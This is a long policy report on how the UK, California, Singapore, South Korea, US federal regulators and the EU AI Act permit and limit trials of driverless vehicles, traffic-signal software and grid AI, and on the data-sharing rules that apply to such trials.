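In Great Britain, taxi laws require licences for drivers as well as vehicles, so a driverless taxi service could not comply with them. Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a separate permit for automated passenger services. The legislation on taxis, private hire vehicles and buses does not apply to services run under this permit. In its 2025 consultation, the Department for Transport said the scheme was meant to avoid the difficulties of applying existing laws and to help businesses find out which services are commercially viable.

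The Act covers vehicles that can drive themselves and vehicles on trial to develop that ability, so it can also cover a service with a safety driver. The national government grants the permit. According to the government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), every local licensing authority in the area must agree if the service resembles a taxi or private hire service. The government must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially.

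Local consent gives cities influence, but it can split up a market. Greater Manchester has ten councils that license taxis, so a company that wants to cover the whole area needs consent from all ten. Germany's state-level area approval involves fewer authorities but gives a reluctant city less power.

The government opened the scheme in 2026. Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, told Parliament on 23 April that safety would be independently assessed and monitored, and published the detailed regulations the same day. The regulations needed no vote to take effect, but a House of Lords committee drew them to the House's special attention on 19 May (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Part 5 of the Act came into force on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement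 No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*).

A permit can last up to five years, the same maximum as a licence for a private hire operator. The first pilots will get permits of only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. A holder that wants to renew must apply between six and two months before the permit expires, so a company with a 12-month permit will have to make its case on perhaps six to ten months of operation.

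The scheme resembles a sandbox in two ways. Its first permits last only a short time, and before granting one the government must consider how far the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. Taxi drivers often help passengers fold a wheelchair or find the right door, and a trial can show whether remote staff and better vehicle design can adequately replace that help.

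The permit does not approve the vehicle itself. Under the government's 2025 plans, the part of the Act that will authorise vehicles as self-driving is due to be working in the second half of 2027. A company that wants to remove the safety driver before then must also satisfy the existing rules on vehicle construction and use.

### California's stages

California has issued testing permits since 2014 and added two further stages in 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permits a company to test with a trained driver behind the wheel. A second permit allows tests with nobody in the driver's seat, but requires the company to have a working communication link to the vehicle, tell local authorities where it will test, and give police and fire crews instructions for dealing with a driverless vehicle.

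The third permit allows deployment, meaning use by the public outside a test. The company must define the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it can drive safely. A domain might include city streets at up to 35 miles per hour in dry weather but exclude freeways and fog. The company must show that it has tested the vehicle in those conditions and get approval before extending the domain.

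Carrying passengers requires separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services. Companies can offer free rides with a pilot permit but need a deployment permit to charge fares. In March 2024 the commission approved a plan by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, to extend its service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, including freeways. Waymo tested freeway rides with its own employees before opening them to the public in November 2025.

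California's scheme has no expiry date and doesn't treat deployment as an experiment. Each stage gives the DMV evidence for its next decision about that company, whereas Singapore's sandbox is also supposed to produce a new law. California's regulators learn from the permits and have revised their rules, but they have no deadline for doing so.

### How authorities narrow a permission

Authorities can also narrow a permission after an incident. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a freeway section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported Waymo's statement that there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, although California's order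 did not apply in other states.

A week later Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. California could restrict freeway driving alone because it grants permission by type of road. Otherwise it would have had to either tolerate the freeway problem or stop rides to which it had raised no such objection. Taking the cars off freeways also reduces the chance of a repeat before the fault has been explained. But if the cars also misread closures and police instructions on city streets, where speeds are lower, the restriction reduces the danger without removing it.

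Regulators went further with Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors. In August 2023, after several incidents in San Francisco, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet, and Cruise agreed. In October a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but not its permit for testing with a safety driver, so Cruise could in principle have resumed testing at that stage and progressed again. General Motors instead stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

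Singapore also narrowed a trial in the same month as California, but on a smaller scale. On 5 November 2026, a Grab vehicle testing a new route for the planned on-demand service turned left at a green light in Punggol while a girl stepped onto the crossing, where the pedestrian signal was also green. *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) reported the LTA's preliminary account that the vehicle had detected and tracked the girl and the woman with her, then braked and steered away when the girl moved, and the safety operator took over. The LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until its investigation ended.

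The LTA acted even though its early data suggested that the system had reacted to the child. It said it would review whether that reaction should change, which concerns how cautious a vehicle should be near children as well as whether the software worked. A human driver who saw a child at the kerb might have waited before turning.

The 2017 rules give the LTA two ways to impose such a limit. It can change the conditions of an authorisation after giving the company at least 14 days to respond. It can also suspend part of an authorisation, and need not wait for the company's response if it acts in the public interest or because of a breach of conditions. The company can appeal to the minister, but the suspension applies in the meantime. Trials on public roads need this faster route, because the vehicles would otherwise keep driving through the same junctions during the two weeks' notice.

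### Vehicles without a steering wheel

All the Waymo cars that carry passengers in California started as ordinary vehicles with steering wheels and pedals. Vehicles designed without them raise a different problem in the United States, where states regulate driving but federal law regulates vehicle design. Federal safety standards were written with a driver in mind and require mirrors and a transparent windscreen.

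A manufacturer can apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption, which usually covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA publishes the application and invites comments. The manufacturer must justify the exemption on one of the grounds in the statute, such as an equivalent overall level of safety or the testing of a new safety feature.

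The statute does not list automated driving as a ground for exemption. In February 2020 NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle to Nuro, whose small delivery van carries only goods. Because the van was battery-powered, Nuro applied on the ground that an exemption would help it evaluate a low-emission vehicle. NHTSA exempted the van from standards on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras, and required Nuro to report on the vehicles' operation. The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is enough for a trial, but makes it hard to recover the cost of a purpose-built vehicle. Since 2017, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to raise the limit.

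NHTSA also runs a programme that exempts vehicles used for research and demonstrations. It covered only imported vehicles until 2025, when the agency opened it to vehicles built in the United States. That August, the agency gave the first exemption for a US-built vehicle to Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has passengers facing each other and no driver's controls.

A federal exemption releases a vehicle's design from a standard but does not authorize driving on public streets, so Zoox still needs California's permits to operate in the state. NHTSA's exemptions resemble a sandbox more than California's permits do, because they are temporary, capped and tied to reporting. But the agency judges each vehicle separately and has no duty to change the standard when an exemption expires.

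### South Korea's general sandbox

South Korea, by contrast, introduced sandbox laws in January 2019 that covered information technology and industry in general, and companies with transport ideas applied under them. A company can ask the government to confirm whether any rule blocks its product. If a rule does, the company can seek an exemption for a real-world test. If the product is ready for the market but existing rules don't cover it, the company can seek a temporary permit. The 2019 laws set the usual period for exemptions and permits at two years, with one renewal.

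An early case was Banban Taxi, an app built by the start-up Kornatus that matched people travelling in similar directions and split the fare between them. South Korea had banned strangers from sharing a taxi since 1982, partly because drivers used to pick up extra passengers without asking the first one. In July 2019 the government exempted the app from the ban in twelve districts of Seoul, between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., when taxis were scarce. Parliament later changed the taxi law, and app-based sharing has been legal nationwide since January 2022. The exemption tested only whether sharing is acceptable when an app, not the driver, chooses the companions, so the result was easy to turn into a rule.

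Separate rules cover driverless vehicles. The transport ministry issues temporary operating permits for test vehicles, and under an Act in force since May 2020 it also designates pilot zones that local governments propose. Inside a zone, companies can get exemptions from vehicle safety standards and permission to carry paying passengers. Another law, in force since October 2023, set up a sandbox for mobility services, which the same ministry runs.

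A general sandbox law spares a company with an unusual idea from waiting for legislators to write a permit for it. The taxi app would not have qualified under Singapore's rules, which cover only automated vehicles. But every driverless trial raises the same safety questions, and South Korea passed a separate law for driverless vehicles. A general sandbox law seems to suit an isolated obstacle, such as the ban on taxi sharing, better than a technology that conflicts with dozens of rules at once.

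### Traffic signals

A city can retime its own traffic lights, so it usually needs no special permission to test signal software. In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a system called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Each junction's computer used cameras to count approaching vehicles, continually updated its timing plan, and sent neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect. *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (Smith, Barlow, Xie and colleagues, 2013) compared test drives under Surtrac with drives under the city's existing timing plans. Travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%.

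Those are large gains, but the team that built the system reported them from just nine junctions, and their size depends on how good the old timings were. The comparison also measured only vehicles. A system that shortens queues for cars may lengthen the wait for pedestrians, so a city should measure both before it extends a trial.

A city can limit the risk of using AI to time traffic lights by not giving the software final control. The equipment at a junction can enforce minimum crossing times and prevent conflicting green lights, whatever timing the software sets. If the software fails, the lights can return to a fixed timetable. Google's Green Light project is more cautious, as it only analyses driving patterns and recommends new timings, and the city's engineers decide whether to adopt them.

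A driverless car has no equally simple fallback. Stopping is often the safest response to a fault, but a car that stops on a freeway or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger. Driving trials therefore need many conditions on place, speed and supervision.

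## What does the EU AI Act's sandbox add?

Most energy and transport sandboxes come from national laws that cover a single sector. The EU AI Act requires every member state to run a sandbox for AI of all kinds, from recruitment software to grid control. The Act came into force in August 2024, but many of its duties apply later. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and sell them or put them to use under their own name. A provider must manage the system's risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works, and make it accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

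The sandbox helps a provider work out how to meet these duties. Participants get advice, an official record of the test and, on certain conditions, protection from administrative fines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the current text gives authorities no new power to suspend rules, so they may use only the discretion that other laws already allow them. For example, an energy regulator may lift a metering rule for a sandbox project only if it already has the power to do so.

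### From application to exit report

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox. States can set one up jointly or join an existing one that covers their own companies equally well. Each state must give its authorities sufficient resources, although the Act sets no minimum budget or staff. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, may open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as an assistant that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Most grid and traffic software will probably go to a national sandbox.

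Under Article 58, authorities must choose participants by transparent and fair criteria and answer applications within three months. Small companies, including start-ups, have priority and pay nothing except, in some cases, exceptional costs. The applicant is the provider, which may bring partners. A network company that develops software for its own use counts as a provider. Unlike in Ofgem's technical sandbox, a start-up could also apply with its own car-charging algorithm and add a network company as the future user. But the Act does not oblige any utility to cooperate, so the start-up still has to find a willing one.

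A company can enter only before it sells the system or puts it into service. The company and the authority then agree a sandbox plan. For the charging algorithm, the plan might limit the trial to 2,000 cars in one district over a winter and fix the voltage at which the software must hand control back to a simple timetable. If the project includes real-world testing, the plan must cover that too, so the company doesn't have to agree a separate document. The Act sets no maximum length for the sandbox period, but it must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it.

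During the test, the authority advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and on whether the company's safeguards work. It must involve the data-protection authority if the system processes personal data, and any other authority whose field the project touches. For a grid algorithm, that would normally include the energy regulator. If the company cannot effectively reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently.

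At the end of a company's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives the company written proof of what it successfully completed. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The exit report does not certify the product, but the bodies that check compliance must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

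The promise of a faster assessment matters little for grid and traffic software. The Act lets providers assess these systems themselves, so there is no outside review before launch for the sandbox report to shorten. The report becomes useful if an authority inspects the product later. It may also help sell the software, because a cautious utility may prefer a product that a public authority has already examined.

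### Testing outside a sandbox

The Act does not cover laboratory tests of unreleased AI, but it does regulate tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets a company run these tests without joining a sandbox. The company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.

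The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. A trial of winter heating demand that starts in April would need the extension to reach the cold months. Many energy trials need more time than that.

Companies must register most tests in an EU-wide database. For critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply and road traffic, they register tests at national level instead. If another organisation, such as a network company, will use the system during the test, the two must sign an agreement on their roles. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

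Participants must also give informed consent. The company has to tell them the purpose, the conditions, the expected duration and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. It must keep a dated record of their consent and give them a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.

A household can agree to let an algorithm charge its car, and withdraw if the car is repeatedly half empty in the morning. The Act's conditions on consent and reversibility are harder to meet at a road junction, because a city cannot ask everyone who passes through for consent, or reverse a green light once the cars have gone. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who "participates" in it. If that includes passers-by, hardly any city could run such a test; otherwise, the consent rule does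 not protect them.

Inside a sandbox, the authority and the participant instead agree on specific safeguards. A city could offer independent monitoring, signs at the junction and an immediate return to the old timings after a fault. This makes the sandbox the safer legal route for traffic signals, although admission can take longer than the 30 days under Article 60.

### Electricity supply and traffic signals

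The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that meaning when it amended the Act in July 2026.

A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

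Software that detects an overloaded transformer and disconnects it clearly qualifies. A forecast that a supplier uses to buy tomorrow's electricity probably does not, because a mistake would cost the supplier money but would not endanger anyone.

An algorithm that charges ten thousand cars at the cheapest hours is harder to classify. Its provider can fairly describe it as a way to lower bills, but a fault could switch on every charger at once, overload the local cable and cut power to a neighbour who depends on a home ventilator. If an independent device at the substation prevents the overload, the fault would only raise bills, and the software would have a good case for falling outside the category. Similarly, traffic light timing software is a safety component if it could show two conflicting greens, but not if separate equipment enforces the safe minimums and a fault may only cause longer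 queues.

The precaution that makes a trial safer may therefore also free the provider from the high-risk duties, though a strict authority could reply that the protective device can fail too. The Act's original recitals, which explain its aims, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. Software that runs the grid itself might not fit that description and so might avoid the high-risk duties, however dangerous its failure. The 2026 text focuses on the consequences of failure, which suggests that such software would be covered.

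Even for a listed use, a provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk. It must then document its reasoning and register the system.

A company that is unsure whether its AI system is high-risk has a good reason to enter a sandbox, where it can get advice on classification. Sandboxes are open to AI of any risk level. Outside a sandbox, the company must classify the system itself to know whether Article 60's testing rules apply. If it wrongly decides that the system is not high-risk, it may run a test without the required approval.

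### Vehicles and the limits of the Act

Automated vehicles fall mainly under the EU's vehicle approval law. A driving system can be high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle approval law, just as it leaves those for trains and aircraft to their own laws. The July amendments added machinery to this group. Under Article 2(2), the sandbox provisions cover these products only to the extent that their own laws have incorporated the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In July 2026, EU legislators still expected this to happen "in due course".

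The amendments created another route for such products. Under Article 60a, a member state may allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in vehicles outside a sandbox if it first adopts a framework for such tests and notifies the Commission. The framework must require a testing plan agreed between the company and the national authority. Most of Article 60's conditions also apply, including the time limit and informed consent, but not the condition that the system's decisions be reversible, which a car turning into a side street could not meet. The authorities involved must cooperate and remove practical obstacles, such as those in the procedures for access to public roads.

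| | National sandbox | Test outside a sandbox | Vehicle test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Articles 57 and 58 | Article 60 | Article 60a |
| Systems | Innovative AI not yet on the market | High-risk AI for listed uses, and in some products such as gas appliances and cable cars | High-risk AI in vehicles, trains, aircraft and machinery |
| Availability | Every member state must offer it | Any member state | Member states that adopt a framework |
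| Approval | Authority decides on admission within three months | Authority approves the plan, and silence for 30 days usually counts as approval | Company and authority agree the plan |
| Time limit | Set to suit the project, with extensions | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| People in the test | Safeguards agreed with the authority | Informed consent | Informed consent |

Article 60a tests are meant to check a system against the AI Act's own requirements, such as those on data, oversight and accuracy. They must also comply with vehicle approval law, although that law may not be applied in a way that makes the tests impossible. Germany's testing permits are based on traffic law and serve a broader purpose, and it is unclear whether the new time limit affects them. If it did, a driverless shuttle could be tested for at most a year, which is shorter than many of Britain's first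 pilots.

A single project can fall on both sides of this divide. For example, a driverless shuttle might request a longer green light from a junction's signal software. The city could test that software in the national AI sandbox, but the shuttle would need permission under vehicle and traffic law, perhaps from another authority and for a different period. Under the Act, the authorities must cooperate, but the project does not get a single permit.

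### The new timetable

The European Union adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. It postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year and the high-risk duties by up to sixteen months.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Every member state has a working AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including grid and traffic safety components | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
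| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new provisions on real-world testing started earlier, on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

Sandboxes must open before the duties begin, which is sensible because companies should be able to get advice first. But if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to admit a grid project, the project will have only one month in the sandbox before the duties apply, and is unlikely to have an exit report by then.

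The transition rules may also discourage companies from joining. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A company with a nearly finished grid-control product could launch it in November 2027 and avoid the duties. If it spent that autumn in a sandbox instead, it would have to meet them in full. The incentive to launch early is weaker for software that changes often.

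Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when EU legislators provisionally agreed on the delay in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). It was probably Spain, which created a pilot by royal decree in 2023, before the Act existed. Data-protection authorities elsewhere, including France's CNIL, already advised AI projects through their own sandboxes, but those do not by themselves fulfil the duty under Article 57.

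Member states also lacked detailed common rules. The European Commission drafted an implementing regulation to specify how the sandboxes work. The public consultation on it ended on 30 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The draft would let authorities charge larger companies for their costs and require a detailed plan for each participant.

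The common rules were still a draft in May 2026. The July amendments require the final version to cover more topics, including the role of data-protection authorities and coordination between national and EU bodies. A country that designs its sandbox before the rules are final risks having to redesign it.

### Common principles for other sandboxes

The AI Act's sandbox cannot help a company whose obstacle is an electricity tariff or a taxi law, unless national law already allows an exemption. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes generally, alongside a proposed European Innovation Act. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, the Commission reasoned that sandboxes exist in some areas of EU law but that the lack of a common approach creates fragmentation and uncertainty. The proposal therefore offers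 a shared framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the recommendation, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government summary.

A recommendation does not bind member states, but Divissenko (2026) argued in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the proposal was more than an exercise in coordination and called it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if trials exposed unnecessary rules and governments then repealed them, though governments can leave a rule in place even after a successful trial.

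EU governments agreed on the common principles for regulatory sandboxes on 4 December 2026, according to a Council statement reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the principles, member states should set clear conditions on who can take part, participants' liability, intellectual property and confidential information. They should also plan how a product reaches the market after the test, and have a procedure for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The text encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, which would make results from different countries easier to compare.

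The principles on cross-border trials could matter most for energy and transport. Suppose a company wants to control car chargers on both sides of the Belgian-Dutch border. An exit report from one country's AI sandbox must have the same legal effect in the other, but a Dutch exemption from a metering rule has no force in Belgium. The recommendation encourages but does not require the two governments to agree on what the trial may do, which authority is responsible for what, and which legal arrangements apply.

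### Will companies choose the easiest country?

The 27 national sandboxes are likely to differ in staff, expertise and strictness. The AI Act gives authorities flexibility in how they run their sandboxes but requires every member state to recognise participation in any of them. Critics fear that companies will apply where the checks are lightest and then use the exit report across the EU. Countries that want to attract technology companies might compete by being more lenient.

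The Commission's implementing regulation is meant to limit these differences by setting common criteria and procedures. An authority must take a foreign exit report positively into account, but it need not accept the conclusions and can still use its ordinary powers to inspect the product. A report from a sandbox known to be lenient might therefore not persuade authorities in other countries.

Energy and transport companies also have less freedom to choose between countries' sandboxes, because their tests depend on physical networks. Under Article 60, the country where a test takes place approves it. A company that wants to learn how its software handles Poland's grid must test it there, under Polish energy rules, whichever AI sandbox it prefers. The fear that companies will choose between sandboxes in this way is more plausible for software they can test anywhere on recorded data.

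Differences in capacity seem to be the more serious problem. A national AI sandbox may receive both recruitment tools and grid-balancing algorithms, and few authorities employ specialists in both. An authority without power engineers may approve an unsafe plan because it misses the danger, or refuse a safe one because it cannot judge the risk. According to the amending regulation, the high-risk duties were postponed partly because member states were late in setting up the responsible authorities.

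The Regulatory Review notes doubts about whether smaller companies have the legal expertise to get through the application and the supervision that follows. Free entry, priority access and simpler procedures partly address this, but companies still have to pay the staff who prepare the documents.

The Act allows member states to set up joint sandboxes for particular sectors. Several small countries could run one for energy, staffed by engineers from their regulators and network companies. They would share the cost of expertise, and companies would have fewer sandboxes to choose between, but each government would have to let officials from other countries help judge risks to its grid.

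## What data may a trial use, and who has to provide it?

A company that wants to test AI software often holds few of the records the software needs. Suppose a start-up has built a program to predict which neighbourhood transformers will overload next winter. To train and check it, the start-up needs the electricity use of the homes each transformer serves, the transformer's load and fault history, and a map of the cables between them. Suppliers, network companies and equipment makers hold these records. A sandbox can let the start-up lawfully use some of them, but it rarely requires anyone to share them.

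### Why the records are hard to share

Household meter readings are personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Half-hourly readings can show when a family gets up and goes on holiday. Location records from cars can identify people even without names, because most journeys start or end at home. Cameras on test vehicles film the faces and number plates of people who have no dealings with the company.

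The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's post-Brexit version of it require a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Both also restrict reuse, so a supplier that collected meter readings for billing cannot simply pass them to a start-up to train a model. It could ask customers for consent, but that takes time, and the households that agree may use electricity differently from those that refuse.

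Network and fleet operators also hold confidential operational data, such as fault records, maintenance costs or the number of times a safety driver had to take over. Competitors and customers can see from these records where a company is weak. The operator bears that risk, while much of the benefit of sharing goes to the software developer.

Some infrastructure data is sensitive for security reasons. The settings of protective equipment, or a map of the cables that supply a hospital, would help an attacker choose a target. A leaked map stays useful to attackers because the company cannot move its substations. Data holders therefore tend to refuse to let copies leave their systems.

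The same record can fall into more than one of these categories. A transformer's load is ordinary operational data, but if the transformer serves a single farmhouse rather than two hundred homes, its load also reveals one family's habits.

### Reusing personal data under Article 59

Article 59 of the EU AI Act loosens the GDPR's limits on reusing personal data for some projects, but only in AI sandboxes set up under the Act. Participants may use data lawfully collected for another purpose solely to develop, train and test an AI system in the sandbox. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 59*, but member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. The European Commission's *Article 59* page lists ten conditions that a project must meet in full.

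The system must safeguard a substantial public interest in one of the listed areas, which include energy sustainability, climate protection, and the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks. The developer can be a private company. Software that warns of overloaded transformers would easily qualify, but an algorithm that helps a supplier buy electricity more cheaply probably would not.

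The company must also need the personal data to meet at least one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, that it could not meet with anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data. This condition may unintentionally prevent the overload software's provider from using Article 59. If a separate protective device keeps the software out of the high-risk category, the provider has no high-risk requirements to meet.

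Transport safety is on Article 59's list, but the article does not apply to the driving systems of driverless vehicles until EU vehicle approval law incorporates the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

Several conditions concern how the company handles the data:

- It must be able to detect high risks to people's rights during the experiment, reduce them promptly and, if necessary, stop using the data.
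- It must keep the data in a separate, isolated and protected environment under its own control, which only authorised people can enter.
- It may pass on the original data only as data-protection law allows, and may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it.
- It must protect the data with suitable technical and organisational measures, and delete it when participation ends or the retention period expires.

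The requirement for an isolated environment could cause friction, because a start-up has to control that environment but a network company may insist that its records never leave its own servers. They might agree to let the start-up control an isolated part of those servers, but an outsider would then be running part of the network company's computing system. This problem does not arise if the network company develops the software itself.

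Article 59 also requires that the use of the data not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned, or weaken their data-protection rights. This largely confines it to tests on stored records. The start-up can check its forecasts against last year's readings, but it needs another legal basis, such as the household's consent, for a live trial that uses a household's readings to decide when its heat pump runs.

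The remaining conditions concern records. The company must keep logs of its data processing for as long as it is in the sandbox, unless another law sets a different period. It must also keep a complete description of how and why it trained and tested the system, along with the test results. The authority publishes a short summary of the project, its aims and its expected results.

Article 59 leaves the rest of data-protection law in place. According to the European Commission's *Recital 140* page, Article 59 provides no legal basis for fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Any EU or national law that restricts data to named purposes also takes precedence over it. Germany's metering law, for example, limits what companies may do with smart-meter readings without the customer's consent, so a German project may still have to ask each household.

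### What the final sandbox rules leave unsaid

Many AI projects cannot claim to serve a substantial public interest, so Article 59 does not help them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and advises on new legislation, raised this on 6 March 2026 in formal comments on the Commission's draft sandbox rules. It asked the Commission to state explicitly that participants still need a valid legal basis under data-protection law. It warned that legal uncertainty could otherwise grow and countries might apply the rules differently.

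The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) required the sandbox plan to indicate whether a project would process personal data and whether the data-protection authority needed to be involved. The EDPS recommended that the plan also define the categories of personal data, how the participant may use them and what safeguards apply. This would help both sides, because a company that knows from the start that it may use meter readings but not customers' payment histories will not build a model that depends on both.

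The EDPS's other comments were about cooperation between authorities. An authority deciding whether to suspend a test over a risk to fundamental rights may have little experience of privacy cases, so the EDPS suggested a clear duty to consult and assist the authorities that handle them. It also proposed that, when selecting participants, sandbox authorities consider which other authorities a project needs.

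The Commission adopted the final rules on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces their recitals, which state that authorities that provide or support access to data should take part where appropriate, in addition to the data-protection authorities. The draft's recitals did not include this point. It could bring in an agency that manages a country's meter data.

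The recitals do not include the statement on legal basis that the EDPS requested. The omission does not change the law, but a company could mistake admission to the sandbox for permission to use its data.

A wider change may come through the GDPR itself, as the Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow its definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would no longer count as personal when the organisation using it has no means of identifying the people. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that companies could also, on certain conditions, rely on legitimate interest to train AI.

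Under that proposal, a network company could keep the list that links codes to addresses and give the start-up only the coded readings. The start-up might then not need to rely on Article 59, but the network company would still need a legal basis for sharing the readings.

According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, EU governments kept the new definition in a June 2026 text but added a safeguard for data passed to third parties. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr, described substantial differences between the Commission and the governments, which mediation had not resolved. A company planning a trial should therefore assume that coded household readings are still personal data if somebody could reasonably trace them to a home.

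### Who can be made to share

None of these provisions forces a holder to release data. Joining a sandbox normally creates duties only for the participant and the authority, so a supplier or manufacturer outside the project can refuse to share its data. The start-up must then persuade the holder or rely on another law that gives someone a right to the data.

The EU's Data Act creates such a right for connected products, such as cars, home chargers and heat pumps, that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. Most of the Act's provisions began to apply on 12 September 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials*.

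A user who owns or rents a product can have the product's data sent to a third party. The company that holds the data must send it without undue delay and in the same quality as its own copy and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. The user pays nothing. The holder can charge the recipient reasonable compensation, but an independent small or medium-sized company pays no more than the cost of making the data available.

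The Act helps operators much more than outside developers because the right belongs to the user. A bus company can have the manufacturer of its electric buses send their battery data to a software developer, even if the manufacturer would prefer to sell its own software. But the developer cannot demand the records of ten thousand home chargers from their manufacturer, because each owner must make the request or authorise someone else to make it. The developer also cannot use the Act to obtain sensor data from a reluctant network company, because the network company is the user of its own sensors.

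If the user is an employer and the data shows where its drivers went, the data holder can release the data only if the GDPR also allows it.

Under an exception in the Data Act, users cannot have data sent to third parties if it comes from testing new products that are not yet on the market, unless a contract allows it. A trial of a prototype charger therefore needs its own data agreement, even if every household is willing to share. The Act also exempts products from most small manufacturers, and it bars the largest online platforms, which the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", from receiving data at a user's request.

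A manufacturer that holds the data can also use its contract with the user to restrict sharing that could undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people. To protect trade secrets, it can require confidentiality measures and withhold the data if the recipient does not agree to them. In exceptional cases, it can refuse outright if it shows that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. It must give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority.

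The developer can complain to that authority or go to court. If both sides agree, they can instead use a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. That is half of a six-month trial, so the parties should agree on how to handle trade secrets before the trial begins. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission has proposed to widen the right to refuse to share data where trade secrets are at substantial risk of misuse, particularly in countries with weaker protection.

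#### Meter readings and network data

The EU's 2019 Electricity Directive gives customers a similar right to have their metering and consumption data passed to an eligible company free of charge. Each member state decides which companies are eligible and how they get access. A 2023 implementing regulation sets out a common model for these procedures, although countries still organise them differently. The start-up could use this route to gather readings from volunteers, but the readings wouldn't show a transformer's total load unless most of the homes on it signed up.

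In Great Britain, outside companies also generally need the customer's consent to obtain detailed readings. Electricity network companies can use half-hourly readings without consent if Ofgem has approved their plan for combining or anonymising them so that nobody can link them to a particular home. A network company that leads a project therefore has an advantage over a start-up working alone.

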